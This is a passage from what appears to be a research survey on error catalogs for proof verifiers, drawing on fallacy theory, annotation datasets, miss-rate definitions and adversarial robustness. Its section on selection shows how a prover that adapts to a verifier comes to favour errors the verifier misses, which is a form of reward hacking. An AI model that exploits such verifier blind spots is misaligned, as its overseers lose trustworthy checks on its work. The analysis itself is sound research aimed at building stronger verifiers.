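In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) use a shorter list of five error types, chosen to capture the main failures they observed. The table compares this list with the other catalogs.

| Catalog | Named error types | How the researchers chose them | What gets a label | Residual category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 8 | Defined first, then injected | Every step | No |
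| Samineni and colleagues | 4 | From the parts of a logical argument, plus format | Whole solution | No |
| Barua and colleagues | 5 | From the main failures observed | Whole solution | No |
| Yari and Koto | 7 | From the stages of solving a problem | First wrong step of a failed solution | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | 4 | From broad sources of error | First wrong step | Yes |

Suppose a problem asks for the perimeter of a 3-by-4 rectangle, and a solution correctly computes the area, 12. Barua and colleagues would call this a comprehension error, Yari and Koto a misread prompt, and Samineni and colleagues a false premise. PRMBench has no class for it. GPT-4o started from solutions to the right question, so a misreading could enter only by accident. This omission is serious for a proof verifier, which should reject even a flawless proof if it proves the wrong statement.

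Only PRMBench lists redundancy as an error. Three of the catalogs list formatting errors, but PRMBench and LSR-Ben do not. A verifier that rejects every "output generation" error, as Barua and colleagues define the term, will reject a correct solution whose final answer is not boxed. This makes sense for an automatic grader, but it reduces completeness if the verifier is meant to judge arguments.

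The number of types in a catalog is a poor guide to the range of errors it covers. Yari and Koto's single "reasoning error" type includes invalid steps, unsupported inferences, missing cases and circular arguments, while PRMBench divides false statements into several classes. A verifier's miss rate on the broad type would average over errors that require quite different checks.

Evidence that annotators can apply these types consistently is limited. Samineni and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human ones, with the weak result already described. The model did especially poorly on format errors because it first translated each solution into formal logic, which loses the format. In LSR-Ben, all three annotators agreed on 76.4% of the solutions and two of three agreed on the rest, but this was after up to two rounds in which they read one another's reasons and could change their minds.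 The figure also isn't broken down by type. The researchers discarded about 15% of solutions, including those without a majority verdict, which probably removed many of the errors that were hardest to classify. Barua and colleagues had native speakers review 20 of a model's labels in each of four languages and report "high agreement" without a number. Yari and Koto had people audit labels proposed by GPT-5 and give no agreement figure.

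A program can label steps exactly in some domains, but nobody has a comparable program for mathematical prose. In Pisano and Navigli's planning puzzles, a planner sorts each move into one of five categories: impossible, leading to a dead end, requiring a return to an earlier state, legal but wasteful, or optimal. It applies the tests in a fixed order, so every move gets exactly one label.

### Choosing types by frequency

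A catalog built from the errors that current models make most often becomes less useful when the next model makes a different mix of errors. It does cover the errors that do the most damage now, and testers can collect plenty of examples of them.

Suppose one prover's solutions contain 1,000 errors: 600 calculation slips, 300 missing cases, 80 unjustified steps and 20 misapplied lemmas. A catalog of the three most frequent types covers 98% of them. A stronger prover attempts the same problems and makes 30 calculation slips, 60 missing cases, 40 unjustified steps and 20 misapplied lemmas. The same catalog now covers 130 of 150 errors, or about 87%. The stronger prover makes no new kinds of error, but coverage falls because it makes far fewer of the cataloged errors and just as many misapplied lemmas.

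A verifier that catches every cataloged error and no others would accept 20 wrong steps from either prover, so the stronger prover is no more dangerous on these problems. But people tend to give stronger provers harder problems, which often need more theorems, and the number of wrong steps accepted could then rise. Tests based on the catalog would not reveal this increase, because they contain no misapplied lemmas.

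Shifts of this size can happen even without a new model. Barua and colleagues classified one model's wrong answers to the same contest problems in nine languages other than English. Output generation errors, such as endless repetition, made up 0.7% of the total when the model reasoned in English and 11.3% when it reasoned in the language of the problem. The share of reasoning errors fell from 47.6% to 34.4%. A catalog based only on the English reasoning could reasonably have omitted output generation errors.

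A residual category, such as "others", helps a catalog's maintainers notice when they need new error types. For example, its share of errors might rise from 5% to 20% with a new prover. Without this category, annotators have to force unfamiliar errors into the nearest named type, and the catalog appears to cover everything.

Injecting errors avoids the dependence on frequency, since a tester can produce 750 examples of a rare type as easily as of a common one. But injected errors also become outdated as models change. PRMBench consists largely of errors that GPT-4o wrote on request, and *GPRM* (November 2026) still lists it among its benchmarks for process reward models. A missing prerequisite in a current model's proof may be much harder to spot than one that GPT-4o produced by editing a correct solution, even though both are the same type of error.

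## Catalogs drawn from the theory of fallacies

A catalog built from the mistakes of current models goes out of date as the models change. Philosophers have much older lists of error types called fallacies, which textbooks commonly define as arguments that seem valid but aren't. AI researchers have turned some of these lists into datasets, and a proof verifier could use them too.

### From Aristotle to the textbooks

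The study of fallacies begins with Aristotle's *On Sophistical Refutations*, which describes thirteen ways for a debater to seem to refute an opponent. Aristotle already had a particular prover in mind, a debater whose errors had to get past an audience. Stock points out in *Deductive Logic* (1888) that Aristotle left out plain violations of the rules of the syllogism because a debater who committed one would be "simply courting defeat".

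Six of Aristotle's thirteen fallacies depend on language. The article *Fallacies* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of division: 5 is 2 and 3, 2 is even and 3 is odd, so 5 is both even and odd. The first premise is true only if "2 and 3" means their sum, but the conclusion depends on treating the two numbers separately. Equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, is another of the six.

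The other seven fallacies do not depend on language. In the fallacy of the consequent, someone reasons that people with a fever are hot, this man is hot, and so he has a fever, when he may be hot from running. This group also includes begging the question and *ignoratio elenchi*, which means proving something other than the point at issue. According to *On Classifications of Fallacies* (Schmidt, 1987), the logician H. W. B. Joseph objected that nothing positive unites this group. "Not dependent on language" is in effect a residual category, though its seven types are named.

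Later textbooks divide fallacies into formal and informal. A formal fallacy has an invalid logical form, which can be shown by putting different terms into the same form. Stock's example is the argument that all salmon are fish because no salmon are mammals and no fish are mammals. The premises and conclusion are true, but the same form would also prove that all salmon are birds. Recognizing an informal fallacy requires attention to meaning or context. A standard example is the argument that death is happiness because each is the end of life. The argument would be valid if "end" had the same meaning throughout, but it means the point where life stops when applied to death and the purpose of life when applied to happiness.

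John Stuart Mill tried to order fallacies by their source, meaning the point at which the reasoner goes wrong. Secor (1997), in *Mill's Fallacies*, describes the five classes in Mill's *A System of Logic* (1843):

| Source of the error | Example |
|---|---|
| Assuming something without evidence | Turmeric cures jaundice, because both are yellow |
| Observing badly | Farmers trust an almanac's forecasts and overlook its failures |
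| Generalizing badly | The laws of our solar system must hold in the remotest parts of the universe |
| Deducing badly | All squares are rectangles, so all rectangles are squares |
| Being confused about what the evidence is | Achilles can never overtake the tortoise |

In the last example, Achilles runs ten times as fast as a tortoise that starts 1,000 feet ahead. While he runs the 1,000 feet, the tortoise moves 100, and while he runs that 100, it moves 10, and so on for ever, so the argument concludes that he never catches it. Mill, in *A System of Logic*, attributes the error to "for ever", which means any number of subdivisions in the premises and any length of time in the conclusion. The distances 1,000 + 100 + 10 + … add up to 1,111⅑ feet, which Achilles covers in a finite time.

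Secor calls this last class a catchall, and asks how anyone can know how a mind has persuaded itself except through the arguments it gives. A verifier has the same difficulty because it has only the written argument, in which a false generalization looks much the same whether the prover observed badly or assumed too much.

In 1878 Alfred Sidgwick suggested passing arguments through a sieve that would remove any with the marks of a fallacy, and counting the rest as logically good. ParaStepVerifier's formula has the same structure, with detectors in place of the sieve, and both approaches can miss errors that nobody has listed.

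### Hamblin's criticism and Walton's questions

By the middle of the twentieth century, the study of fallacies survived mainly as a chapter in introductory textbooks. Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) called the usual chapter "debased, worn-out and dogmatic", bound to tradition but ignorant of its history, and almost unconnected with modern logic. Many philosophers agreed, and the book revived research on the subject. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hitchcock examined six of the most widely used textbooks in 2023 and found little improvement.

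Later critics also attacked the definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems valid but isn't. Readers differ on what seems valid, and an argument that begs the question can be valid. A more practical problem for someone building a verifier is that many entries name a kind of argument that is often good. A verifier that rejected every "appeal to authority" would reject every proof that cites a theorem.

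Douglas Walton's alternative starts from the kind of argument and asks what would make an instance of it good. An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of reasoning, and each scheme carries critical questions that the person using it should be able to answer. In the scheme for expert opinion, *E* is an expert in some subject, *E* asserts *A*, and therefore *A* is true. Aberdein, in *Mathematical wit and mathematical cognition*, applies Walton's six questions for this scheme to mathematics. In slightly simplified form, they are:

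- **Expertise:** How credible is *E* as an expert?
- **Field:** Is *E* an expert in the field that *A* belongs to?
- **Opinion:** What did *E* assert that implies *A*?
- **Trustworthiness:** Is *E* personally reliable?
- **Consistency:** Does *A* agree with what other experts assert?
- **Backup evidence:** Does *E* have evidence for the assertion?

Aberdein takes many examples from Dana Angluin's 1983 list of joke proofs. In one, the author saw Richard Karp in an elevator, and Karp said that a problem was "probably NP-complete" (roughly, as hard as any problem in a large and important class). Karp is a leading authority on NP-completeness, so the first two questions, about his expertise and field, have good answers. The opinion question does not, because "probably" doesn't imply that the problem *is* NP-complete. In Angluin's next joke, the paper states the result as fact and cites "Karp,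 personal communication". The argument is no better, but a reader can no longer see that Karp said "probably".

The same questions apply to a cited theorem. Suppose a proof needs the function *f*(*x*) = *x* to have a largest value for 0 < *x* < 1, and cites a standard textbook for the theorem that continuous functions attain a maximum. The book is credible, in the right field and reliable, other books agree with it, and it contains a proof. The citation fails only the opinion question, because the theorem in the book is about closed intervals, which include their endpoints, and this interval doesn't. The function gets arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it, so it has no largest value there.

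A misapplied lemma, as the earlier catalogs call it, is therefore a bad answer to the opinion question. Circular citation fails on backup evidence instead. If paper A relies on paper B, B on C, and C on A, each paper may report the next one correctly, but none has any evidence behind it.

Walton's method also distinguishes questions the prover answers wrongly from questions the prover leaves open. An open question weakens an argument, while an answer of "no" defeats it. *LeanPRM* and *AdvancedMathBench* disagree on this point in their definitions of a misapplied lemma.

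For proofs, though, good answers to all six questions are not enough, because they create only a presumption that the conclusion is true. In 1802 Gian Francesco Malfatti proposed a way to fit three circles into a triangle so that they cover the largest possible area. Mathematicians accepted it for more than a century, so the consistency question had a good answer. A 1967 result showed that the proposal is wrong for every triangle.

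Another gap is that some fallacies do not reduce to the misuse of any one scheme. Walton listed eight, including equivocation, begging the question and *ignoratio elenchi*. Aberdein replies in *Observations on Sick Mathematics* that equivocation can spoil many different schemes and that begging the question can be detected only over a longer stretch of argument. This seems right, but a verifier still has no cue for when to check for these fallacies.

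### Fallacy lists as datasets

The best-known fallacy dataset for language models is LOGIC, which Jin and colleagues released in 2022. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024) describes it as 2,449 examples of 13 types of fallacy, mostly from quiz websites, with a companion set of 1,079 examples from news about climate change. The types include circular claim, false dilemma, equivocation and "deductive fallacy". Some types cover more than their names suggest. For example, *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) notes that "intentional fallacy" also includes shifting the burden of proof, moving the goalposts and "no true Scotsman".

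Researchers disagree on how many fallacy types the same five datasets contain. *Multitask Instruction-based Prompting for Fallacy Recognition* (2023) combined LOGIC with four other datasets and counted 28 distinct types, while *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners* (2025) counted 29.

In *MAFALDA*, Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023) merged several earlier datasets into a collection of 9,545 unannotated texts and another 200 that they annotated by hand. They found 260 fallacies in those 200, using a taxonomy of more than 20 types. They define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. This excludes one of their own examples of circular reasoning, "We know God exists because he made everything". If God made everything, then God exists, so the premise entails the conclusion.

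Helwe and colleagues also collected scores for how well annotators agreed in earlier work. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means roughly the agreement expected by chance, but the studies used different statistics, so their scores are only loosely comparable. Agreement was 0.79 among annotators who looked only for personal attacks. It was 0.515 for Reddit comments, where annotators looked for one fallacy at a time, and ranged from 0.46 to 0.60 for political debates. For propaganda techniques in news articles, agreement was 0.26 at first and 0.60 after the annotators reconciled their differences.

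A narrower task doesn't necessarily help. *Flee the Flaw* (2024) covers 400 LOGIC arguments of only four types and asks annotators to match each argument to one of 20 templates. The paper calls its agreement of 0.54 high, though it would be moderate by Helwe and colleagues' standard. The paper gives the templates' coverage as "0.83%", presumably meaning 83%, so a fair number of arguments fitted none of them.

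Some of this disagreement is legitimate. One example in *MAFALDA* is the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because they won the last one. A reader who thinks the earlier win has no effect will call this false causality. Another may think the earlier win helps but isn't enough, and call the argument causal oversimplification. Helwe and colleagues accept either label, whereas most datasets keep only one.

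This limits what a model's accuracy can show. Suppose 30% of the items in a dataset have two defensible labels and the dataset records only one of them. A perfect judge who chose at random between defensible labels would score 85% on average. A model that scored 95% would have learned the annotators' preferences among defensible labels as well as the fallacies.

Schmidt quotes a good explanation of such cases that Richard Whately gave in 1826. People usually leave a premise unstated, and the label depends on which premise the reader supplies. The same thing happens in algebra. Aberdein reproduces a student's solution of (*x* + 3)(2 − *x*) = 4, which sets *x* + 3 = 4 or 2 − *x* = 4 and gets *x* = 1 or *x* = −2. Both answers are correct, but the written solution doesn't show which premise is missing. It relies on a false statement if the premise is "when a product is 4, one factor is 4", and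 it contains an invalid inference if the premise is the true rule that when a product is 0, one factor is 0.

More recent work often allows several labels from the start. *ForEx* (2026) gives each statement a set of labels and adds a new one when at least half of a group of models assign it. It first drops models whose labels are outliers, which removes noise but could also remove a model that was right when the others shared a mistake. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) tested a catalog of general reasoning failures on twelve models in eleven languages, and two or more categories applied to 50.1% of the failures. Labels that apply together differ slightly from competing interpretations of one flaw, but both make it hard to compare miss rates between types of flaw.

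*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) reports much better agreement. Its dataset has 19,492 generated arguments, each meant to contain a particular fallacy, and the model that checked them was over 95% consistent with a panel of five experts. But that model also rejected each argument that did not clearly fit its intended type, and generation was repeated until one did. Because the errors were injected and selected to be easy to classify, the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would agree with experts on arguments that people or models produce for their own purposes.

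Datasets can also make detection look easier than it is. *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* tested whether models could tell fallacies from valid sentences, but it took the fallacies from LOGIC and the valid sentences from an unrelated collection. A model could therefore do well by recognizing the quiz-website style of the LOGIC examples.

### Fallacies in proofs

Several of the traditional types have close counterparts in mathematics:

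| Fallacy | Counterpart in a proof |
|---|---|
| Begging the question | Assuming the result, or something that depends on it |
| Equivocation | Changing the meaning of a defined term |
| Hasty generalization | Proving one case and claiming them all |
| Consequent | Using the converse of a theorem |
| *Ignoratio elenchi* | Proving a different statement |
| False dilemma | Leaving out a case |
| False cause | None |

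Aberdein documents hasty generalization in serious research, citing Wu-Yi Hsiang's published attempt to prove Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The reviewer Gábor Fejes Tóth complained that Hsiang treated "the most critical case" and then asserted that the same method covered the rest, often just where one would expect difficulties. Arguing from one case is fine if the case is typical and the method plainly carries over, so asking the critical question is more useful here than naming the fallacy.

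Equivocation turns up in attempts to refute Cantor's theorem that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. Some authors sent the logician Wilfrid Hodges arguments that allowed natural numbers to have infinitely many digits. Hodges replied that they were right about those objects, but that "natural number" already has a meaning.

Begging the question is harder to pin down. Aberdein analyzes a spurious proof that every point inside a circle lies on its circumference. Let the circle have center *O* and radius *r* = 2, and let *P* be a point at distance 1 from *O*. Choose *Q* on the line from *O* through *P* so that *OP* · *OQ* = *r*², which puts *Q* at distance 4. Let *R* be the midpoint of *PQ*, and let *U* be a point where the perpendicular bisector of *PQ* meets the circle. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

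$$OP\cdot OQ = OR^2-RP^2 = OU^2-PU^2.$$

The left-hand side is *r*² and *OU* is *r*, so *PU* = 0 and *P* is on the circle.

Aberdein counts this as a question-begging definition and puts the fault at *Q*, arguing that only points on the circumference have such a *Q*. That can't be right, because *Q* exists in this example, at distance 4. *U* doesn't exist, because the bisector's closest point to the center is the midpoint *R*, at distance 2.5, and the circle's radius is only 2. The error is an unproved claim that two curves meet. An expert on fallacies, using a scheme and its critical questions, still identified the wrong step.

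Aristotle's list has no entry for assuming that an object exists. The nearest entry is "many questions", which later textbooks apply to questions with a hidden assumption. The list also has no entry for calculation slips, division by zero or inequalities that point the wrong way. Most of these would fall under "deductive fallacy" in LOGIC, a label that marks an argument as invalid without identifying the kind of error.

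A traditional fallacy label may fit a mistake without helping anyone find it. Isaac Newton calculated the increase in a rectangle's area when its sides *A* and *B* grow by *a* and *b*. He subtracted (*A* − *a*/2)(*B* − *b*/2) from (*A* + *a*/2)(*B* + *b*/2) and got *aB* + *bA*. George Berkeley objected that the increase is (*A* + *a*)(*B* + *b*) − *AB*, which is *aB* + *bA* + *ab*. For a 3-by-5 rectangle whose sides each grow by 1, Newton's method gives 8 and the correct answer is 9. One could call this *ignoratio elenchi*, since Newton's calculation is correct for a different pair of rectangles. But one would apply that label only after finding the mistake by checking which rectangles the problem is about.

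A list of fallacies is a poor substitute for a catalog of mathematical errors. Critical questions are more useful to borrow, particularly "What does the cited theorem actually state?", because a verifier can use them to decide what to check without rejecting every citation.

Fallacy theory also covers how a bad argument wins acceptance, which catalogs of mathematical errors mostly leave out. Angluin's list includes "proof by intimidation", which consists of the word "trivial", and proof by cumbersome notation, which invites readers to assume that someone else has checked the details. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein, 2020) describes an experiment in which Inglis and Mejía-Ramos showed people an informal argument about the digits of π. Students and research mathematicians both found it more persuasive when it carried the name of its author, the prominent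 mathematician Tim Gowers, and the difference was statistically significant for the research mathematicians. A tester could look for the same weakness in a model verifier by submitting a wrong proof with and without a famous name, or with and without the word "trivial", and comparing the verdicts.

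## What robustness over a fixed catalog means

Calling a verifier robust over a catalog might mean that it catches most errors of every listed type, or that no prover, however determined, can get it to accept an error of a listed type. A verifier can meet the first, weaker standard and still fail the second.

### Average and worst-case miss rates

Suppose a catalog names *m* error types, each with a test *e<sub>j</sub>* that equals 1 if a step contains an error of that type and 0 otherwise. These tests define the catalog's error types, and a verifier's judgments may not match them.

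A wrong argument *a* is of type *j* if the first of its steps to meet any test meets test *j*. (If that step meets several tests, the earliest on the list counts.) Three quantities then describe how well a verifier handles the catalog:

$$\mu_j=\Pr(\text{accept } a \mid a \text{ is of type } j),\qquad w_j=\max_{a\text{ of type }j}\Pr(\text{accept } a),\qquad W=\max_j w_j.$$

The average miss rate *μ<sub>j</sub>* is the probability that the verifier misses an error of type *j* in a random argument from a stated source, such as one model's attempts at olympiad problems. The worst-case miss rate *w<sub>j</sub>* is the probability of a miss on the argument of type *j* that the verifier handles worst. This is still a probability because a model may give different verdicts on the same text. *W* is the largest *w<sub>j</sub>* over all types, and it is the relevant rate if a prover can choose both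 the type of error and the example.

Average and worst-case rates can differ greatly even for a very simple type of error. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested programs that compare a model's final answer with the correct one. One program accepted 16% of the answers that were off by one. Because it tolerated a relative error of 0.01%, it accepted all of these answers when the correct answer was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller. A prover whose problems all have answers of at least 10,000 can therefore be off by one every time and still be accepted.

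If a verifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, *w<sub>j</sub>* can only be 0 or 1, and one accepted example makes it 1. Benchmarks report averages instead, and the highest *μ<sub>j</sub>* in a table shows how often a prover would get an error accepted if it could choose the type of error but not the example.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction in learning theory. Its weaker goal is a verifier that errs on at most a small share of arguments from a fixed source. If one of a million candidate verifiers is perfect, the paper's bound implies that about 1,800 labeled arguments are enough to find a verifier with an error rate of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. But if a prover revises and resubmits its argument after each rejection, its arguments no longer come from that source, and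 the guarantee no longer applies.

A stronger goal is a verifier that, on most problems, accepts no wrong argument. This can be much harder to learn. If the learner sees one random correct solution per problem, and the verifier must accept most correct solutions, the number of examples needed can grow roughly in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers rather than to its logarithm.

### Errors on and off the list

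An uncatalogued error is one that meets the definition of no named type. Let *q<sub>j</sub>* be the share of a prover's wrong arguments that are of type *j*, and let *q*<sub>0</sub> be the share whose errors are all uncatalogued. If the verifier accepts a share *μ*<sub>0</sub> of the latter, the share of all wrong arguments that it accepts is

$$A=\sum_{j=1}^{m}q_j\mu_j+q_0\mu_0.$$

An argument with both a named error and an uncatalogued one counts under the named type, since catching either error is enough to reject it. Because the tests apply to steps, *q*<sub>0</sub> also includes arguments whose only fault is not in any single step.

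Suppose that every *μ<sub>j</sub>* is at most 5% and the named types cover 98% of the wrong arguments. Even if the verifier accepts every uncatalogued error, *A* is at most 0.98 × 5% + 2%, or 6.9%. This low bound applies only to the prover that supplied the arguments, because another prover may have a much larger *q*<sub>0</sub>.

A bound on the worst case limits only the contribution of the named types. If *W* is at most 5%, they add at most 5 percentage points to *A*, whichever prover writes the arguments. The term *q*<sub>0</sub>*μ*<sub>0</sub> can still be anything up to 100%, since a prover could make only uncatalogued errors.

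### A verifier built from a list

ParaStepVerifier is the clearest real example of a verifier that defines correctness by a catalog. Taken literally, its formula, *V* = ∏(1 − *e<sub>j</sub>*), passes every step without a listed error, so *μ*<sub>0</sub> equals 1 if the verifier raises no false alarms.

*Right Is Not Enough* tests the system on MathOlympiadEval, a dataset of 204 competition problems with solutions by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning in each solution and sorted the flawed ones into five types: guessing, circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and logical fallacies. Of the problems, 146 require an answer and the rest require a proof. On those 146, the models got 80.1% of the answers right, but only 39.7% of their solutions had sound reasoning.

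A verifier that checked only the answers would accept 59 of the 88 flawed solutions, a miss rate of 67%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) counts such acceptances as false positives if the designer wants to reward valid reasoning.

One of the flawed solutions contains an error that is not on ParaStepVerifier's list. The solution's last step claims that 5(*x* − 3)/(*x* − 5) equals 3 whenever *x* > 5. This is false, since the expression equals 7 at *x* = 10, but 3 happens to be the right answer to the problem. The annotators labeled the step a calculation error. The paper leaves calculation errors off the list in ParaStepVerifier's prompt because function calls can often deal with them. The step fits none of the list's four specific patterns, which are guessing, unsystematic trial and error, circular reasoning and mishandled inequalities.

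The prompt is broader than those four patterns, though. Its final instruction is still to reject any step with a calculation error. The list also ends with a catch-all category, "logical fallacies", defined as "any flawed reasoning or invalid inference". This category accounts for 59.8% of the flawed solutions in the dataset, so the rest of the catalog covers only about 40%. If the category is included, robustness over the catalog means little more than soundness, as it does with "does not follow".

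The residual category also makes the system's results harder to interpret. When Gemini 2.0 Flash gave one verdict on each whole solution, its F1 score for identifying flawed solutions was 75.89. Running the same model as ParaStepVerifier raised the score to 83.39. Adding only the list of errors to the whole-solution prompt gave 82.78, while checking step by step without the list gave 73.68, so the list accounts for nearly all of the gain for this model. The specific patterns may have helped, or telling the model to look for any flawed reasoning may have been enough. Testing a prompt with only the residual category would help settle this.

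### A rare error under selection

Suppose that 2% of a prover's wrong proofs contain uncatalogued errors, and that the verifier accepts 90% of these and 5% of the rest, which contain only errors of the named types. It then accepts 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 90%, or 6.7%, of all the wrong proofs.

Now suppose the prover adapts to the verifier. In each round, each kind of error's share of the wrong proofs is proportional to its share in the previous round multiplied by the rate at which the verifier accepted it. Uncatalogued errors account for 1.8 of the 6.7 percentage points, so they make up 27% of the wrong proofs in the next round. The table shows two rounds of this process for this verifier and for one that misses only 10% of uncatalogued errors.

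| | Uncatalogued share, 90% missed | Wrong proofs accepted | Uncatalogued share, 10% missed | Wrong proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 6.7% | 2% | 5.1% |
| After one round | 27% | 28% | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| After two rounds | 87% | 79% | 7.5% | 5.4% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of uncatalogued to named errors by *μ*<sub>0</sub> divided by the miss rate for named errors. That factor is 18 for one verifier and 2 for the other. The verifier with the 10% miss rate never accepts more than 10% of wrong proofs, however long the process runs.

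The two verifiers look much the same before the prover adapts. They have identical scores on every named type, and on 500 of the prover's wrong proofs they would accept about 34 and 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The value of robustness over the catalog therefore depends on *μ*<sub>0</sub>, which no test built from the named types can measure.

The example leaves out correct proofs, which also become more common when the prover favors what the verifier accepts. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze this kind of training with replicator dynamics, a model of natural selection in which types with above-average fitness become more common. In their model, wrong solutions die out if the verifier accepts correct ones more often than wrong ones. They assume the verifier accepts all wrong solutions at the same rate at any one time, but note that this rate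 may drift during training.

With two kinds of error, the drift can be large. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs, the same rate as for uncatalogued errors. The gap between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong proofs starts at 83 percentage points and falls to 11 after two rounds. What this does to the prover's output depends on how often the prover was right to begin with:

- If half of its proofs are correct at the start, 98% are correct after two rounds. Most of the remaining wrong proofs have uncatalogued errors, but there are few of them.
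- If 1% are correct at the start, about 30% are correct after two rounds and 60% have uncatalogued errors. The verifier now accepts 82% of everything the prover writes, and two thirds of what it accepts is wrong.

Further rounds of selection don't help much in the harder case because the verifier accepts correct proofs and uncatalogued errors equally often, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. A low rate of accepting wrong proofs on easy problems may therefore be a poor guide to how a verifier will do on problems the prover can rarely solve.

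Real training doesn't always follow this reweighting. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums with a verifier that also accepted near misses, and within about 50 steps the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. In other runs, rare habits that the verifier wrongly rewarded died out if they came with worse arithmetic. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) also found no amplification of wrongly accepted code in three model families. A high *μ*<sub>0</sub> thus allows uncatalogued errors to take over but doesn't guarantee it.

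### The cost of a longer catalog

If uncatalogued errors are the problem, an obvious remedy is to add more types to the catalog. But every test can also raise a false alarm, and under the ParaStepVerifier formula one false alarm is enough to reject the whole proof. Suppose a verifier applies five tests to each step, and each test wrongly objects to a valid step 1% of the time, independently of the others. A valid 40-step proof has to pass 200 tests, so the verifier accepts it with probability

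$$0.99^{5\times 40}\approx 0.13.$$

With eight tests per step, the share of valid 40-step proofs accepted falls to 4%. To accept 90% of them with five tests per step, the verifier would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 1,900 per test. The problem is harder to see on short solutions. Solutions in MathOlympiadEval average about five steps, and the same five tests would accept 78% of valid solutions of that length.

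The calculation is too pessimistic if the tests tend to raise false alarms on the same steps. If all five tests always did so, they would accept 67% of valid 40-step proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, measured the downside of a similar rule, which rejects a proof if any one of several checks finds a flaw. A model reads the whole proof, then concentrates on each half and then on each quarter, for up to seven checks in all, so the checks are divided by portion of the proof rather than by error type.

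On 1,000 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions with a single check and 85.0% with the full procedure. The share of wrong solutions it caught rose from about 66% to 82%. Seven independent checks, each with the single check's false alarm rate, would have accepted only about 55% of the correct solutions, far fewer than the full procedure did.

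Some of the apparent false rejections may not be mistakes, either. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 supposedly correct solutions that GPT-5-mini had rejected under the procedure. In 10 of them, the model had found a critical error that the benchmark's graders had missed. In 6 it had objected to something minor, and in 4 its objection was nonsense. For the weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, so how much harm extra checks do depends heavily on the model that does the checking.

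A verifier can also review each objection before acting on it. The system in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) must confirm an error before it rejects a proof, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) prompts a model to audit possible errors and mark the false alarms. If such a review removes 80% of the false alarms in the five-test example, the verifier accepts 67% of valid 40-step proofs instead of 13%. But if the review also dismisses 10% of the real errors that the tests caught, a 5% miss rate rises to 14.5%.

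### The parallel in image classification

Researchers have studied the robustness of image classifiers to a limited list of attacks for more than a decade. An adversarial example is an input an attacker designs to make a classifier give the wrong label. Much of the early work allowed only small changes to a given image, such as changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The set of images within such a limit is called a perturbation ball, and a classifier is robust on it if it labels every image in the ball correctly.

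A perturbation ball corresponds to a single error type, and researchers soon began studying robustness to several at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, distinguish the average error rate over several types of perturbation from the error rate against an attacker who picks the worst type for each image. For a simple artificial task, they proved that no classifier can do better on average than guessing against both tiny changes to every feature and larger changes to a few. The conflict was milder on real images, where models trained against several types usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than models trained against each type alone.

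They also found that an attacker can do better by mixing types, such as a little noise with a small rotation, even when the classifier resists each type separately. A prover might similarly combine a slightly vague definition with a slightly loose citation, neither of which is bad enough on its own to meet a test for an error.

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained classifiers against an attack that could switch between three types of perturbation as it searched for the most damaging change. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, accuracy against the union of the three types was 47.0%, up from 40.6% for earlier methods. An attacker limited to three known types of small change could still defeat the classifier on more than half of the images.

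Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, studied attacks that a classifier's designer did not plan for. They trained classifiers against small changes to every pixel and tested them on six other attacks, including artificial fog, snow and warping. On their scale, a score of 100 means that a classifier does roughly as well as one trained against the attack being tested.

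| Training | Score on the known attack | Average score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Changes of up to 4 per pixel (out of 255) | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Changes of up to 16 per pixel | 89.1 | 37.5 |

Training against the known attack also helped against the others, where both trained classifiers did much better than the untrained one. But stronger training raised the score on the known attack by 17 points and lowered the average on the rest by about 5. Someone who looked only at the known attack would have picked the classifier that did worse on average against the rest. The same could happen to someone who chooses between verifiers by their scores on a catalog.

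Later work has not closed the gap. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) assumes that new attacks will keep appearing and studies how to update a deployed classifier quickly without losing its robustness to old ones. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe even robustness to small perturbations as largely unsolved. They consider it necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and the same can fairly be said of robustness over a catalog. They add that attacks on language models are harder to study because researchers almost always leave the attacker's inputs unbounded.

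The parallel fails in one important respect because a perturbation ball is defined without judging correctness. A program can subtract one image from another and check whether the largest difference is within the limit. The correct label carries over from the original image because such a small change doesn't turn a cat into a dog. But for most error types, checking whether a step contains the error requires deciding whether the step is wrong.

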